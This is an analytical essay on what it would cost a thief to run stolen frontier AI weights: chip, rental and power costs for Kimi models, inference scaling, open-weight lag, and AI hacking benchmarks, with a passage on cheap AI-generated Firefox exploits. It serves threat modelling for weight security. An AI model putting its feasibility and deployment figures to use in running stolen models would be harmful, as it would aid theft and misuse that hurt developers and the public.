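Electricity is a minor expense for one server. SemiAnalysis's figures for K2.6's output per chip and per megawatt imply about 1.7 kilowatts per B200, or 14 for a server of eight. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $12,000 a year.

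The server itself costs far more. The current top server of this kind has eight B300s and 2,304 gigabytes of memory, enough for two copies of K2.6's weights at 8 bits. The Next Web (2026) puts its US list price at around $550,000. Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the price had nearly doubled to about $1 million in China, where US export controls restrict sales.

Renting avoids the initial payment. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives these prices for 28 November:

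| Server with eight chips | Memory | Price per chip-hour | Server per hour | Server per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,128 GB | $6.88 | $55 | $480,000 |
| B200 | 1,440 GB | $9.52 | $76 | $670,000 |
| B300 | 2,304 GB | $10.85 | $87 | $760,000 |

At these rates, buying a B300 server in the US becomes cheaper than renting one after about nine months, ignoring power and premises. But rental prices vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* uses a retail price of only $2.60 per chip-hour for the B200, based on a cost model from the summer of 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* suggests that the market may be weakening again. Somebody who signs a long contract could pay much less than the November price.

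### Why small operators pay more per token

Operators with many users save money by batching, which means serving requests together so that they share each fetch of the weights.

Epoch AI calculates memory read times for a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Blackwell chips. K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so reading all the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. Reading the cache of one conversation of about 8,500 tokens takes 0.0005 milliseconds. The rack could therefore read the caches of about 1,800 conversations in the time it takes to read the weights once.

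By the same arithmetic, writing 1,000 tokens in each of 100 conversations takes 0.92 seconds, and doing so in 870 conversations takes 1.3 seconds, so nearly nine times as much output takes only 42% more time. Beyond about 870 conversations, calculation takes longer than fetching data, and adding more conversations only makes each one slower. With prompts of 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the limit falls to about 130 conversations because attention needs much more calculation.

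These are ideal speeds, but tests on real servers show the same pattern. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* measured the effect in May 2026, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The results are for groups of four B200 chips and groups of eight H200 chips.

| Chip | Requests at once | Output speed per request (tokens a second) | Tokens read and written per chip, per second | Cost per million tokens |
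|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 4 | 111 | 947 | $0.57 |
| B200 | 16 | 67 | 2,319 | $0.23 |
| B200 | 64 | 32 | 3,879 | $0.14 |
| H200 | 4 | 91 | 384 | $1.02 |
| H200 | 16 | 47 | 798 | $0.49 |
| H200 | 64 | 17 | 1,174 | $0.33 |

Serving 64 requests at once on the B200s costs about a quarter as much per token as serving four. These costs assume $1.95 per chip-hour for a B200 and $1.41 for an H200, and count both input and output tokens. Counting only output tokens makes the cost per token nine times as high, or about $1.26 per million for the largest B200 batch and $5.15 for the smallest.

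SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explains that smaller batches give each user faster output but reduce the total output of each chip. In its example, which uses another model, making output ten times faster for each user cuts each chip's total output to about a thirtieth.

Output tokens cost the most when the model handles a single request at a time. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A user reported on Moonshot AI's page for the model that 16 H200s running it generated 16.8 tokens a second for one request and 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests. At November's rental prices, a million output tokens would cost about $1,800 in the first case and $210 in the second.

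Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. Each layer of K2.6 contains 385 small networks called experts, and a token uses only eight of them. With 64 requests, each expert handles an average of 64 × 8 ÷ 385, or about 1.3, tokens per step, so the chips do little work for each weight they fetch. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a solution that spreads the experts across 128 H200s, so that each expert receives requests from the whole cluster.

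DeepSeek's service, which averaged about 227 servers, suggests that running a model at large scale increases the output of each server. Each of its servers used chips older than the H200 and generated about 8,600 tokens a second. A B200 server running K2.6 generates about 3,450 in the SemiAnalysis test with the largest batches, even though K2.6 has slightly fewer active parameters than DeepSeek's models. Some of the difference is due to DeepSeek's easier workload, which had less input per output token and more text already in its cache.

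A developer with millions of users can fill its batches for most of the day, and a thief who runs 100 copies around the clock can fill them just as well. A thief with one task can't. The higher cost per token of running partly empty batches therefore falls mainly on thieves who have little work for the model, and their total bill is small anyway.

### Copies on three budgets

The SemiAnalysis measurements give a rough estimate of how many copies of K2.6 a thief could run. The estimate assumes 4-bit weights, prompts of 8,000 tokens, answers of 1,000 tokens, and each copy generating its answer at about 32 tokens a second.

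1. Four B200s can serve 64 requests at once at this speed. A server has eight, so it can run 2 × 64 = 128 copies.
2. The server processes 8 × 3,879, or about 31,000, tokens a second. One in nine is an output token, which gives about 3,450 output tokens a second, or 27 per copy once the time spent reading prompts is included.
3. A B200 performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so a B200 counts as 2.27 H100-equivalents.
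4. A thousand H100-equivalents are therefore about 440 B200s, or 55 servers, which can run 55 × 128 = 7,040 copies.
5. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents are about 44,000 B200s, or 5,500 servers, which can run about 704,000 copies.

Longer prompts reduce these numbers. In Epoch AI's estimate of what the world's Blackwell chips could produce, output falls fortyfold when prompts grow from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The table's long-prompt column applies the same reduction.

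| Budget | B200s | Copies, 8,000-token prompts | Copies, 128,000-token prompts | Yearly rent at November prices | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 128 | 3 | $670,000 | 14 kW |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 440 | 7,000 | 180 | $37 million | 0.75 MW |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 44,000 | 700,000 | 18,000 | $3.7 billion | 75 MW |

The long-prompt column is pessimistic for an AI agent that works for hours on one project, because it assumes that the model processes all 128,000 tokens from scratch for every 1,000 it writes. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* found that in recorded coding sessions with a median input of 140,000 tokens, a cache could in theory supply a median of 99.2% of the input. The number of copies for such work is probably well above the long-prompt figure, but each conversation still takes up memory.

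The choice of chips also matters. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a thousand H100-equivalents could be 125 servers with eight H200s each. Each server can handle 32 requests at once at about 29 tokens a second, so together they could run 4,000 copies. Servers with eight H100s would be awkward because their 640 gigabytes of memory only just match what K2.6 needs.

With short prompts, a copy on a full B200 server costs about $5,200 a year, 15 times as much as on DeepSeek's service, because the chips cost nearly five times as much per hour as DeepSeek assumed and each server runs fewer than a third as many streams as DeepSeek's. A copy is still cheap compared with an employee if it can do the employee's work in one stream. If it needs many attempts at each task, the same chips can do the work of fewer employees.

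A group that needs dozens of copies of a stolen model for a fraud or an attack can therefore afford to run them if it can find several hundred thousand dollars. Running thousands of copies costs tens of millions of dollars a year at November prices, which almost any state and some criminal organisations could afford. Running hundreds of thousands costs billions of dollars a year and uses as much electricity as a small city, and few actors other than states could pay for that or conceal it.

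### The ceiling for all Blackwell chips

Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion output tokens a second with a model like K2.6 if prompts are 8,000 tokens long, 6 billion if they are 25,000 tokens, and 500 million if they are 128,000 tokens. There were about 3.4 million of these chips, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

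Emberson and Sevilla require at least 35 tokens a second for each user. At that speed, the chips could run about 570 million copies with short prompts or 14 million with long ones. Total capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips.

To reach these figures, Emberson and Sevilla calculated how long each step would take if it were limited only by calculating speed or only by memory speed, and used the longer time. They then adjusted the results to fit 111 tests of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak calculating speed and 30% of their peak memory speed.

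For short prompts, the estimate implies about 5,900 output tokens a second per chip, nearly 14 times as many as the B200s produced in the SemiAnalysis test above. Larger batches and better chips explain some of the difference. Speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once, explains another part. Emberson and Sevilla expect it to multiply total throughput by 1.6 to 2.

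The estimate may also be too high. The largest tests of K2.5 and K2.6 used systems much smaller than the full racks in the calculation. Speculative decoding can also reduce output, as Umans, a small company that sells access to AI models, reported in *Kimi K3 from day zero*. It lowered K3's output by 27% on one setup. The 20 billion is therefore plausible as an upper limit, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary operator would achieve.

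The 44,000 B200s in the largest budget are equivalent to about 1.3% of the Blackwell chips in the estimate. If a thief could use them as efficiently as Emberson and Sevilla assume, the chips would support more than 7 million copies, ten times the number in the table. At the efficiency SemiAnalysis measured on single servers, they would produce about 19 million tokens a second, or 0.1% of the ceiling.

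### If the stolen model is much larger

K2.6 may be a poor stand-in for the best closed models. Epoch AI guesses that K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for output as Moonshot does for K2.6. Epoch AI supposes that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells at cost, which would mean GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run. For a model like GPT-5.5, the number of copies in the table would fall by about the same factor.

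Kimi K3 is better evidence because it has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2.6 and more than three times as many active ones. At 4 bits, its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a B300 server but not on a B200 server. The chip-rental company Thunder Compute reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running K3 as a service. But Umans ran it on a single B300 server, which could process 16 new prompts of 8,000 tokens at once and generate more than 32 tokens a second for each.

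That is an eighth of the number of copies of K2.6 that a B200 server can run. If a B300 counts as the same number of H100-equivalents as a B200, a thousand H100-equivalents could run about 880 copies of K3, and a hundred thousand could run 88,000. Umans did better by using one B300 server to read prompts and another to write answers. The pair served 64 requests at once, or 32 per server.

Larger models therefore cost more per copy to run and require a higher minimum outlay, but only an enormous one would be too expensive for a rich thief to run at all. A model with 28 trillion parameters, ten times as many as K3, would take up 14 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fit in a single GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 20.7 terabytes. At November's B300 price, renting the rack's 72 chips would cost about $6.8 million a year, which would exclude most criminal groups but not a state.

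### If the thief has the wrong chips

Developers tune their models for particular chips, and a thief may have different ones. Anthropic, for instance, uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs. But the weights are only numbers, so software can convert them to another format.

The cloud company Baseten had to convert Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released in a 4-bit format suited to H200s. Baseten could not convert the weights directly to the 4-bit format that Blackwell chips handle fastest, so it expanded them to 16 bits and compressed them again, using sample data to preserve the model's quality. SemiAnalysis found that converting K2.6 to this format more than doubled the output of B200s at a given speed per user.

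AMD's chips work too, though older ones are expensive to use. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200 Inference Evaluation* (2026) found that Nvidia's B200s ran K2.6 only 17% faster than AMD's MI355X, which delivered 1.42 times as many tokens per dollar. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T*, AMD's older MI300X processes about a tenth as many tokens as Nvidia's B300 and costs four times as much per token.

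The user who ran K3 on H200s had problems with both of the main serving programs. One failed because a fault made it load far too much data onto each chip. The other worked after two small fixes, but the H200s lack hardware for K3's number format, so they had to convert the weights as they ran. The H200s generated about 9 tokens a second per chip with 54 requests, while Umans' B300s generated 69 with 16 requests and much longer prompts. A thief with unsuitable chips can therefore expect to run several times fewer copies, though the model should still work.

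### If the thief lacks skilled staff

Running a large model well takes experience. On its single B300 server, Umans cut the longest pause in K3's output from about 22 seconds to 1.26 seconds by changing how the server mixed reading prompts with writing answers. Its choice of hardware also mattered, since each B300 produced three times as much output as a B200. An inexperienced operator could easily miss such improvements and need several times as many chips.

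But companies other than the leading developers also have these skills. Umans funds itself, had no agreement with Moonshot and received no advance briefing. It downloaded K3's weights when everyone else did, offered the model to customers the same day and made it generally available six days later. If a firm like that can run one of the largest open-weight models within a day, a state or a wealthy criminal group could probably hire people who can run a stolen model.

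Umans could use existing software to serve K3, because SGLang and vLLM both added support for it on the day of its release. Moonshot had also been working with the maintainers of such programs. Nobody would add support for a stolen model with an unpublished architecture, so the thief would need engineers who can write serving software as well as operate it. But if the model resembles a published design, as K2.6 resembles DeepSeek-V3, much of the necessary code already exists.

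## When better answers need more computation at the time of use

The more computation a model uses on each task, the fewer tasks a thief can complete on a given set of chips. Inference scaling improves a model's answers by using more computation per task, and a thief has to pay for that extra computation just as the developer does. The more a model's performance depends on it, the weaker the premise that running the model costs far less than training it.

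### How extra computation improves an answer

A model can use more computation by reasoning at length before it answers. If DeepSeek's R1 generates 50,000 tokens to answer a question that V3 answers in 1,000, R1 uses about 50 times as much computation. An operator can also run a model many times on the same task and keep the best result.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can check each answer. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 99.4% for a hundred. More attempts won't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. If nobody can check the answers, the operator may have the right one among the hundred and not know which it is.

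*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, says that extra computation helps most with tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, such as some mathematics and programming. It also helps with tasks that take people a long time. An operator can spend a thousand times as much on a hard proof as on an easy question, whereas a larger model costs more to run on every question.

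### Ord's argument about theft

Citing Villalobos and Atkinson's work on the trade-off between training and inference, Ord reports that ten times as much inference on a task improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. The gains often level off once inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

An earlier version of the report, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), turns this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

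effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, 10 times as much inference improves performance about as much as 5 times as much pre-training (10^0.7), and 100 times as much inference improves it about as much as 25 times as much pre-training (10^1.4). In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP when it uses 10,000 times as much inference. The rule gives a slightly lower figure, about 10^26.8 FLOP.

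Ord then imagines that pre-training stalls near the level of GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, while the computation spent on each task grows a hundredfold. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. In Ord's scenario, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many, or tens of thousands. A thief who wanted to use the model at scale would still have to pay the whole running cost, which would be most of the total cost. Ord therefore concludes that free weights would bring "relatively little economic benefit".

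Ord seems to have become more cautious about this conclusion. He argued in the February version that inference scaling reduces the value of securing model weights, and in the October version that it "somewhat" reduces that value.

### What theft saves at three levels of effort

Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and runs as efficiently as Kimi K2.6. The thief rents a thousand H100-equivalents for $37 million a year, enough to run about 7,000 copies at normal effort. The table shows how much theft saves as a share of the cost of training the model and running it for one year.

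| Computation per task | Copies' worth of work on the thief's chips | Share saved with the same chips | Yearly rent for 7,000 copies' worth of work | Share saved for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7,000 | 93% | $37 million | 93% |
| 10 times normal | 700 | 93% | $370 million | 57% |
| 100 times normal | 70 | 93% | $3.7 billion | 12% |

With a fixed number of chips, inference scaling doesn't change the share of the total cost that theft saves, but the thief gets less work done for the same money. Ord's conclusion applies to a thief who needs a certain amount of work done. At a hundred times normal effort, that thief needs $3.7 billion a year for chips, and anyone who can afford that could probably have found another $500 million for training. A thief with only $37 million still could not have trained the model, but at a hundred times normal effort gets no more work from it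 than 70 copies would do at normal effort.

The saving is $500 million in every row. It would be much larger if the developer had reached the same ability through pre-training alone. By the rule of thumb, matching a hundredfold increase in inference takes about 25 times as much pre-training, or $12.5 billion at the same prices. If the developer split the increase in pre-training evenly between a larger model and more text, the model would have five times as many active parameters and cost five times as much to run. Running 7,000 copies would then cost $185 million a year, and stealing the model would save more than 98% of the first year's cost. The $12.5 billion figure is very uncertain, since the exchange rate Ord cites between pre-training and inference gives anything from $4.5 billion to $50 billion.

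### A few dangerous tasks

Ord makes an exception for someone who wants very good results on a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. With so few tasks, that person can use a great deal of computation on each one.

At November prices, a B200 server running K2.6 costs $670,000 a year and generates about 109 billion output tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost roughly $6. If a task normally takes a million output tokens, using 10,000 times as many costs about $62,000. Ten such tasks would keep the server busy for 11 months. Even at this extreme level of effort, running the model costs this thief about a thousandth of what it cost to train.

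Paying for extra computation may not improve the thief's answers much. Ord points out that current methods often reach a plateau that no amount of additional computation can overcome. A program can check whether a proof is valid, but it usually can't check whether instructions for making a weapon would work, so a thief who generates a thousand answers could have no good way to choose between them. Extra computation should be more useful for attacking software, because the thief can try an attack on a test system.

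Ord's exception also reduces the need for theft. If extra computation lets weaker models reach a dangerous level, a rogue actor might be able to use one that anybody can download.

### When the extra computation goes into training

Developers can also use inference to improve the weights. For example, a model can work at length on many mathematical and programming problems, and the developer can check the solutions and train the next model on the best ones. Ord suggests that a similar method might work for essays, with a model writing and editing many drafts and selecting the best. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference. A thief gets the improved weights without paying for any of this computation.

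Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example. It combined a neural network, which suggested promising moves, with a search that used the network thousands of times to look ahead. With the search, the program played much better than the network alone. In each round of training, the program played 25,000 games against itself, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network then guided a better search in the next round. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification.

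After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185. AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, was rated 3,739. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's final network reached 3,055, which is professional level. Someone who stole the network could therefore have played at a professional level with very little computation per move, but would have needed more computation for search to gain the other 2,130 points.

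Training of this kind could reverse the result in the table. Suppose the developer spends another $500 million on training so that the model needs only 10 times the normal effort, instead of 100 times, to achieve the same results. Doing the work of 7,000 copies would then cost $370 million a year instead of $3.7 billion. Stealing the weights would save $1 billion in training costs, which is 73% of the $1.37 billion first-year total, compared with 12% before the extra training.

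Ord was unsure whether the method would work for language models and noted in October 2025 that no one had yet seen a developer use it successfully on them. xAI reportedly used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when developing Grok 4, but Ord thought the model had not improved much as a result. By contrast, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that large-scale reinforcement learning had produced large gains in ability, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology news site Techkoll.

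### Pre-training sped up in 2026

Ord's scenario also assumes that pre-training stalls or advances only slowly. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord argues that developers had made little progress scaling up pre-training since GPT-4. OpenAI tried scaling it up by another factor of ten with GPT-4.5 and soon retired the model.

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that can be used to check this. The data give the pre-training loss, also called log-perplexity, of the company's base models, which have been through pre-training but not reinforcement learning. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. A lower loss means better prediction.

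OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own computer code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) that an unreleased model has reached 0.732. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 48%. Letting a model reason before it answers does not lower this loss, so inference scaling cannot explain the improvement.

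Most of the improvement after GPT-4 came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll, other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

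Ord's description was therefore fairly accurate for OpenAI up to the end of 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, despite coming almost three years later. The loss fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI used only a small amount of text, and later models may have done well because developers trained them on more code. But in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three results were strongly correlated. This makes the focus on code less worrying, though it doesn't test OpenAI's own figures.

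A pseudonymous forum user offers another explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and so could apply two years of accumulated research all at once in 2026. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's explanation, and the stall may have been mostly limited to OpenAI.

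It matters little to the value of stolen weights whether OpenAI was catching up or pre-training has become permanently faster. Either way, the weights of late 2026 contain pre-training gains that the weights of 2025 did not, and a thief would get those gains without paying for the training. The thief might still pay more to run the model, since a lower loss can come from a larger network.

### Gains from outside pre-training

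Ord's conclusion depends on assuming not only that pre-training has stalled, but also that reinforcement learning adds little compared with inference scaling, because what the model learns from reinforcement learning is in the weights too. Pre-training loss can't show whether that second assumption is true because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage.

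Ivanov estimated how much models improve when the loss stays the same. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model released a year later than another with the same loss scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that improvement could have happened without better pre-training. The plausible range is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to closed models.

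That half includes both better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning on each question, and the study doesn't separate them. A thief would get the benefit of the reinforcement learning for free but would have to pay for the computation that longer reasoning uses. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that further training alone could turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers. If they are right, stolen weights could become far more valuable even without further progress in pre-training.

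### Scores at different levels of spending

The most direct test is to run the same model with different amounts of computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* includes a chart of OpenAI's results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. In versions or settings that used more computation, o1's score rose from 25% to 32% and o3's from 76% to 88%. The gap between o1's best score and o3's worst was 44 points. o3 also used more computation than o1, which may explain some of that gap, but a thief who had o1's weights couldn't count on matching o3 just by buying more chips.

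On a broad set of benchmarks, the most expensive settings seem to add very little. OpenAI sells "pro" versions of some models, which do more computation on each question. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o3 scores 147.06 and o3-pro 147.51, while GPT-5 scores 150.00 and GPT-5 Pro 150.29. Epoch AI's trend for leading models is 16.6 points a year, so these gains equal about a week to ten days of progress. The margins of error are wider than the differences, and the standard versions already reason at length, so the comparison only measures the effect of the last increase in computation. It suggests that a thief could save money by using the standard setting for most tasks, with little loss of quality.

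Some recent progress probably depends on using a lot of computation when the model runs. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, did not speed up. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so a thief who could run a stolen model only briefly might miss some of the recent gains. But Epoch AI suggests instead that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

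These comparisons between settings mostly involve models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may gain more from extra computation. Techkoll reports that METR, in a research note of 5 December 2026, suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR offers this as a possible reason why OpenAI's loss fell so much faster in 2026 while broad measures of ability kept to their earlier trend. The ability to use a long chain of reasoning well is in the weights, so a thief would get all of it, but would need plenty of chips to take full advantage of it.

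## What a thief could have without stealing weights

A rogue actor gains little from stealing a model if it can get one almost as good more easily. It could download an open-weight model, train its own model on a stronger model's answers, or use the stronger model through the developer's service. The gain from theft is the stolen model's advantage over the best of these substitutes. In 2026, open-weight models were usually three to eight months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In hacking, the difference in ability was sometimes much larger than those months suggest.

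### How far open-weight models trail

Analysts usually measure the gap by matching scores. For a model released on date D, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, finds the earliest date T on which any closed model scored at least as high:

lag = D − T

For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first closed model to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind.

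*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) also found an average gap of 8 points on the same index. Leading models gain 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's trend, so 8 points is nearly six months of progress. This differs from the four-month lag because the lag measures only how long ago closed models passed a given score, not how much they have improved since.

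The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam design. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the test results under this formula:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 90% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applies the same method to GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open-weight model in June.

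Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead lets them complete tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. When the best closed model has a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model has the same rate on seven-hour tasks. Mozilla also found that the length was doubling faster for open-weight models, every 3.9 months, which would shrink the gap if both trends continued.

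Later in the year, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measured the lag in hacking, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared two of the newest open-weight models with the leading closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

| Source | Date | Basis of the comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
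| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Many benchmarks, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro on nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on nine benchmarks | 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
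| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about two months behind, but CAISI included some tests with unpublished questions, and V4-Pro did worse on those. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to what a thief would gain. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that each benchmark suits the models of its own era, so a single set can't fairly compare several generations.

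Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a rougher estimate in an essay on 30 November 2026, writing that US developers are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). That fits the measurements, although it covers closed Chinese models as well as open ones. Amodei had a reason to stress how close the race was, because he was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic.

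All these figures are measured from a model's public release. Developers use their models internally before release, and a thief might steal one at that stage. The thief's lead over open-weight models would then be longer than the table suggests.

### The gap in hacking

An average over many skills can hide a large gap in one of them. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Stealing Mythos Preview instead of using GLM-5.2 would have helped a hacker a great deal but given almost no benefit to someone who wanted help with science questions.

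Measuring the lag in months can hide this too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro only four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched dated from November 2025 and February 2026. The few months it was behind included April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had ever recorded.

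Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, looked much closer to the frontier on the company's own tests. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The British and American institutes then tested its hacking skills together, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

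| Test | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that could run any code on the target, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The institutes tested the US models without the safeguards on the public versions. That is the right comparison for a thief, because those safeguards don't come with the weights, though it exaggerates the gap for an ordinary customer.

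The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results don't show how often either model would succeed against a well-protected company. It is also unclear whether the gap will last. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve anything on its test of long attacks. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed within months.

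Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before they ship the fixes to users. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, a free model, could turn such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A group that only wanted to attack Firefox users in this way would not need a stolen model.

### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

How close open-weight models stay to the frontier depends largely on what a few Chinese companies decide to publish. In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder said the company would probably keep its top models open, according to The Express Tribune's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that makes this less certain. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company is still committed to open weights but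 will now approve the release of each model's weights separately from its online service.

DeepSeek will compare each new model with the best open-weight and closed models in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The rules depend on the result:

- **L1:** A model weaker than the best open-weight one can go out under standard procedures.
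- **L2:** If a model matches or beats the best open-weight one but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test it without external safeguards and get approval from its ethics committee.
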